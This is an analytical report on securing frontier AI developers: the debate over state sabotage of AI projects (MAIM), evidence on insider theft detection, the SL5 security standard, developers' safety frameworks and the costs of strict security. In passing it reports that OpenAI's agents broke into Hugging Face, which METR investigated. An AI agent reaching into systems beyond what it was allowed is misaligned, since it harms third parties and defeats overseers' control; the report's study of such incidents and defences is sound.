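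On this argument, rivals could probably sabotage an advanced AI project because it requires huge data centres that are hard to hide or protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes. A government that understood this would expect to lose any project that frightened its rivals enough, so it would hold back.

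When survival is at stake, an attack could be worth almost any expense or loss. Governments have acted on similar reasoning before, as with Stuxnet. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the US also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as the situation superpowers are already in, but argues that it needs maintenance. The paper recommends that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

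### What the critics say

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which improvement goes too far. A government might also fail to see a rival's progress or misjudge how dangerous it is. Sabotage might not achieve much, since the victim could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere.

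The main worry about sabotaging a rival's AI project is escalation. In 2018 the US declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and so leave the American project alone. If the US expected that, the threat of sabotage would not deter it from continuing the project.

Other critics question whether such a standoff could last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage would slow AI down rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without giant data centres. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that each side would have to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than the other could complete it. Security would also have to keep out criminals while letting rival governments look in. On RAND's scale,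 that means stopping OC3 attackers but not OC5, which would be an odd target for a company.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misplaced. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it is finished. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible.

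They also propose making AI research carried out entirely by AI systems a red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to act. They argue that a red line can be vague and still deter, since no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though the US has never said exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. They think the danger of escalation comes from racing to build superintelligence, and that agreed rules would reduce it.

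Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can work without a precise limit, but their example also supports their critics' case. If vague American threats have protected the power grid from cyberattack, similar threats could protect American AI projects, so rivals could not count on sabotaging them.

Their answer about identifying the attacker is only partly convincing, because it explains why a developer might be deterred but not what happens after an attack. A government that can't tell who sabotaged its project may retaliate against the wrong country. If the sabotage is hidden so well that the victim blames faulty equipment, it delays the project but doesn't serve as a warning to stop.

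Another of the critics' objections is harder to answer. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that stops its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. Those benefits are more modest than preventing superintelligence.

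MAIM is more persuasive as an explanation of why a frightened government might sabotage an AI project than as a plan for keeping the peace.

### Does this apply to companies?

Companies share some of the motive. A developer's leaders might believe that a competitor is about to gain a permanent lead, or that its carelessness could kill everyone. The second belief would give them a reason for sabotage unrelated to market share. A single employee could also hold that belief and might act on it without asking anyone.

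But losing a race does less harm to a company than conquest does to a state. The company can sell itself, change its products or close, and its staff will find other jobs. It can also go to court, complain to a regulator or tell its government what it has learned about a dangerous rival, whereas states have no authority above them that can reliably stop one.

Deterrence also requires the other side to know about the threat. A government can announce that it will disable certain AI projects, and its own courts are unlikely to punish it. A chief executive who made the same announcement would be giving prosecutors evidence. Companies can therefore sabotage each other only in secret, which might delay a competitor but could not create the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The attack on Lonestar, for example, was not an attempt at deterrence.

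Companies are more likely to be the victims of MAIM than to practise it, because they run most of the leading AI projects. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether governments have sabotaged private companies before. If a government disabled a foreign developer's training run, that developer's competitors would benefit whether or not they had asked for it. The victim might suspect one of them, but if several benefited equally, it could not tell which one to suspect by looking at who benefited.

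## Which defences have worked, and what do they cost?

Good defences make an attack less likely to succeed and the attacker more likely to be exposed. Successful detection is much better documented publicly than successful prevention, partly because a theft that never happened leaves nothing to report. If a bribed engineer gives up because the files are out of reach, the attempt won't appear in any study.

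### How do companies discover a theft?

The most detailed data on theft by insiders come from CERT, the Carnegie Mellon group that also studied sabotage. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 cases brought by US prosecutors. Non-technical employees discovered 72 percent of the thefts for which the discoverer was known, compared with 11 percent for all the insider crimes in CERT's records. Typically a customer said something, a colleague noticed odd behaviour, or a new competitor suddenly appeared. In one case, former co-workers saw the thief showing a slightly altered version of their company's software at a trade show.

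ASIS's *The Usual Suspects*, a study of all 102 successful US prosecutions for trade secret theft from 1996 to 2014, puts more weight on technology. Most of the cases include no account of how the theft was discovered, but in those that do, companies had often been monitoring employees' computer use. Both findings can be true if people need a reason to look at the logs, as Google did with Ding.

Competitors also report thefts to the victim or the police. A bartender at MasterCard's headquarters collected confidential material and offered it to Visa, which told the FBI. Pepsi did the same in 2006 when someone offered it Coca-Cola's secrets. ASIS also counts Boeing among these competitors, though the credit belongs to the employee who reported a colleague, not to the company.

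Some thefts are discovered purely by luck. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) describes a research engineer who sold secrets to a foreign company for more than five years. The victim found out when it interviewed one of the foreign company's former workers for a job.

Victims of hacking find the evidence themselves more often than outsiders alert them. In the attacks that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim found the first signs 52 percent of the time, an outsider alerted it 34 percent of the time, and the attacker announced the break-in, often to demand a ransom, 14 percent of the time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also gives a median of 14 days before discovery, but 122 days for espionage. Intrusions that used one hidden access tool lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, which is not long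 enough to show how those intruders got in.

All these figures leave out thefts that nobody noticed, and the court cases also leave out most of the thefts that were noticed. *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which companies dealt with 72 percent of insider incidents internally, without police or lawyers.

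### Limiting who can see what

Limits on access do little against employees who steal what they work on. About three quarters of the thieves in CERT's 48 cases had permission to see what they took, and none needed administrator privileges.

Limits on access seem to make theft more complicated. In 21 of the cases, a ringleader recruited others or stole for some larger plan, and in just over half of these the leader had access to only part of the material. Moore and colleagues found that the more a company divides access, the more planning and accomplices a theft needs. Ringleaders planned more than a month before leaving in 71 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for people acting alone. The researchers found warning signs in all 21 cases, but unlike the employers, they knew what to look for.

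Some thieves get round limits on access. Collins and colleagues studied 29 thefts that benefited foreign organisations, and could establish what the thief was allowed to see in 21 of them. Ten of those 21 thieves lacked permission for the material they took, and some had bribed colleagues or used colleagues' logins. Chen had no access after leaving TSMC, and relied on former colleagues who still had it.

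### Logs and departing staff

Many insiders steal around the time they leave a company. In CERT's cases, 56 percent of the thieves took material within a month of leaving, and 65 percent had already accepted another job or started a competing company. A company can therefore learn a lot by checking the recent downloads of everyone who resigns, which is far cheaper than watching all employees all the time.

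Such checks usually detect a theft after it has happened. Gary Min, a scientist at DuPont, began downloading large numbers of documents in August 2005. DuPont noticed only in December, when Min announced that he was moving to its competitor Victrex, according to TaoSecurity's *Combat Insider Threats with Nontechnical Means* (2007). Victrex was not accused of any part in the theft, and it helped the authorities collect evidence.

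Late detection can still prevent the worst damage if the thief has not yet used the files. ASIS describes an engineer who downloaded a syringe maker's secrets before resigning. The company found the downloads, and FBI agents reached the engineer's hotel room before a planned flight to India.

Exit checks miss people who start stealing early, as 29 percent of the thieves CERT studied did, and people who take only what they remember. Confidentiality agreements are weaker still, since 44 percent of the thieves had signed one. They are still worth having because they help a company show a court that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

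### Working with the FBI

GE Aviation's work with the FBI against Xu is the best public example of stopping a spy before a serious loss. Fox News reported that GE called the effect on the company "minimal" and credited early detection, its digital systems and its partnership with the FBI.

GE may not have been the first to detect a problem. According to WCPO, a Cincinnati television station, local FBI agents noticed the engineer's trip to China and then worked with GE. Neither GE nor the government would say how investigators learned of the trip. If the tip came from an intelligence agency, GE could not have replaced it by spending more on its own security. The investigation was also hard on the employee Xu had approached, whose home, phone and car the FBI searched.

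### Courts and sanctions

Lawsuits work best when there is evidence that a thief took files. In May 2017, three months after Waymo sued, a judge ordered Uber to return the files Levandowski had taken and to keep him away from work on the laser sensors in dispute. By then the files were 17 months old. AI methods improve so quickly that a developer using 17-month-old ones would need more than four times as much computing as one using the latest. xAI's suit against OpenAI never led to an order like the one against Uber.

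Trade sanctions can act much faster. When the US restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, the company was within months of its deadline to produce about 60,000 wafers a month. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that within a month, Jinhua's American and even European suppliers had left and expansion work had stopped. Jinhua then gave up making memory chips, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

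The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) justified the restrictions by saying that Jinhua's new factory, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened American companies that supply parts for military systems. Jinhua was later acquitted (The Star, *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case*, 2024), but too late to save its plans.

The restrictions stopped Jinhua but not China's memory industry. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Bans Exports to Chinese DRAM-Maker* predicted that the restrictions would, if anything, speed up China's drive for self-reliance. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now expects increasingly fierce competition between another Chinese company, CXMT, and Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. Sanctions also depend on the target needing what they cut off. Jinhua needed foreign machines, but a Chinese AI developer that already can't buy the best American chips has less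 to lose.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is the most ambitious public plan for protecting AI developers. Thiergart and colleagues published its first draft in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the standard, but their involvement does not commit either company to adopting it.

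The standard is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It protects the models a developer considers dangerous enough to need it, along with the research and software that would let someone else build similar ones. It also covers the data going into those models, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which an attacker could use to copy them. It is mainly intended for developers whose AI is close to doing AI research without people.

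| Group | Main requirements | Likely effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No link to outside networks; weights kept in inner zones that run only approved code; a cap on how fast data can leave | Large transfers between sites go by encrypted disk, which may rule out training across distant data centres |
| Physical | Buildings based on US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets | No wireless devices and almost no windows in protected areas |
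| Machine | Chips that decrypt data only inside themselves and run only authorised code | Current commercial chips fall short, and new designs take years |
| Personnel | Five grades of vetting and monitoring; two people for sensitive operations | Closer monitoring at work, and restrictions after leaving |
| Supply chain | Checks on suppliers and parts; quarantine for outside data | Delays, with screening that skilled attackers can still beat |

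The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare. It leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough without the government's help. It also leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions, which looks like a serious gap after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the research training programme MATS, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

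Most of this is excessive for a developer worried only about commercial rivals, which can aim for SL3 instead.

### What have developers promised, and what have they done?

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will manage severe risks from their models, including theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent.

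These scores cover all of risk management, not just security, and they judge what companies wrote rather than what they did. The researchers' complaint about wording still matters for security. Companies often say they "may consider" an important step, or will take it "as appropriate", so outsiders can't tell whether they have broken a promise. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together.

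In its framework, OpenAI promises extra security during development for any model that has reached, or is forecast to reach, its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the spring of 2026, calls the details vague or missing. Anthropic gave more detail in its February 2026 risk report, which describes allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. The essay counts the first as an SL4 measure but says the second falls short of SL4 because the network, not the hardware, enforces the limit.

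Laws have begun to require some of what developers had only promised to do. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine would be 0.5% of the cost of a $200 million training run. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

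Independent estimates of developers' actual security are informal. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that some were much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Developers may well have improved in between, but neither source explains its method, so the estimates could also differ because different people made them.

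Recent lapses make a general rating of SL3 look too high. In March 2026, an error in Anthropic's website software revealed its Mythos model earlier than planned, and later that month the company accidentally published source code for its coding tool. Rivals could learn from both lapses without spying. In April, outsiders used a contractor's access to reach Mythos itself. Anthropic may still have guarded its weights well throughout, so a single rating is a poor measure of security at a company with so many different things to protect.

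### Which old lessons still apply?

Few people need to handle a model's weights, so developers can protect them with methods that older industries use for valuable objects. They can limit access, require two people for sensitive steps, keep records and check suppliers. They can also cap outgoing data, which wouldn't protect a chemical formula because the formula is too small for a cap to stop.

The old methods protect research secrets poorly, because researchers remember what they learn and can lawfully join a competitor. Limiting what each researcher knows more strictly would help, but Thiergart thought that compartmentalising knowledge as US secret programmes do would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

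The habit of reporting suspicious offers should transfer better. AI researchers know many people at rival companies, so they are well placed to notice when a new colleague knows too much about a rival's work. A developer could also tell recruits to bring nothing from their old employers and report any who do, as Visa and Pepsi reported the people who approached them. This costs almost nothing, and it deters the people who matter most, those who hope a rival will be grateful for stolen secrets. But each company has to do it for its competitors' benefit, which will be hardest for a company that is falling behind.

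### Slower research and less scrutiny

No one has measured how much strict security slows AI research, but a rough estimate is possible because the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months. If security slowed a developer's progress by 10 percent, then after a year the developer would be about five weeks behind and would need 11 percent more computing, which would add $22 million to a $200 million run. A 25 percent slowdown would add about $60 million. These figures are probably too high for most companies, because security does not slow progress that comes from other people's published work.

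Safety research could suffer more than these averages imply. Much of it is testing the newest models in unusual ways, which requires giving many people access to the same models a security team wants to restrict.

Outside investigators would find it even harder to get access. METR's investigators could explain the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them read its agents' records. Under the SL5 Standard, a visitor without the highest vetting grade would need a constant escort in any area with access to protected material. An investigation would still be possible, but a company that didn't want one could use this rule as a good excuse to refuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that models used only inside companies already get little or no outside scrutiny, and these are the models it treats as most important to protect.

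### Restraints and wrongful suspicion

Security measures also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Collins and colleagues recommend that companies monitor staff's communications with competitors, but in AI the person at the competitor is often a friend, a former supervisor or a possible next employer. Employees who expect to be watched may also hesitate to tell a regulator about a danger. The US government guidance that the SL5 Standard builds on warns that using personnel records to look for insiders could raise significant privacy concerns, and advises involving lawyers.

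The worst publicly documented cases of wrongful suspicion involve scientists of Chinese origin. In May 2015, FBI agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, at gunpoint. Prosecutors accused him of sending China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case four months later, after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device.

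More cases failed under the Justice Department's China Initiative. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial for allegedly hiding ties to a Chinese university. The jury deadlocked, and a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, saying they could no longer prove it.

The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who then led the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in its decisions. But he said that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

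Suspicion based on nationality is also poor security. Almost two thirds of the inside thieves in the ASIS study were US citizens, so a company that watched only its foreign staff would have missed most of them. Collins and colleagues found that 22 of the 29 thefts they studied benefited the thief's country of birth. But they had chosen only thefts that helped foreign organisations, so their figure doesn't cover employees who steal for a domestic rival.

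Repeating these mistakes would badly hurt AI developers. Thiergart informally estimated that a very high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens, and that some may be irreplaceable. Driving such people out can help another country far more than a stolen file would. US officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communism in 1950, kept him under partial house arrest for years and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

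### Are the costs worth bearing?

Those who want much stronger security reply that going without it would be worse. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for a national effort to reach SL5, because AI is spreading through the economy and defence while AI models make weaker attackers more dangerous. Thiergart adds that sabotage could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development, since a developer delayed at that point might never catch up. On this view, most of the benefits of AI lie in the future, and slower research is worth accepting to keep them.

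Money should not be the main obstacle to better security. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. It proposes securing the riskiest internal models first and asking staff which restrictions they could tolerate, so that the measures don't make people unwilling to work there.

The SL5 Task Force answers the worry about speed well. Buildings and chips take years, so a developer can start on those now and postpone restrictions on daily work until a model needs them. The standard also puts its strictest rules only around the weights, and lets researchers try new code in confined areas elsewhere on the protected network. This makes quite a strong case for preparing early, but a much weaker one for imposing SL5 on every researcher today, when nobody knows how well the vetting works and a commercial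 rival can learn so much by hiring.

### Can competitors defend themselves together?

The same attackers often target more than one developer, so a warning from a rival can be more useful than another guard. *AI Security Priorities* ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. It also said that no single company could handle state attackers, and that governments should give developers classified intelligence about threats. RAND disclosed to the reviewers that several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but sharing warnings is unlikely to be the most profitable measure on the paper's list.

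Developers already do some of this, as Anthropic did when building its case against Chinese copiers.

Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other about attacks, though less than companies sometimes fear. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A 2015 law explicitly protected such sharing, but it lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress at first revived it for only a few months. Companies can therefore exchange the internet addresses an attacker used or the pattern of its false accounts, but they can't use the same meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

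AI developers also cannot agree to stop hiring each other's researchers, which would be the most direct joint defence against leaks. Google, Apple and four other technology companies had agreements not to approach one another's staff until the Justice Department intervened in 2010. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. A shared list of researchers suspected of theft would carry similar legal risks, and could end someone's career because of one company's mistake.

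A developer that tells its rivals exactly which files an intruder wanted also reveals which of its projects matter. It can reveal less by describing how the attacker behaved but not what it was after, or by reporting through a trusted third party. The victim still bears the embarrassment of reporting while its competitors get most of the benefit, so the companies that know the most about attacks have little reason to report first.
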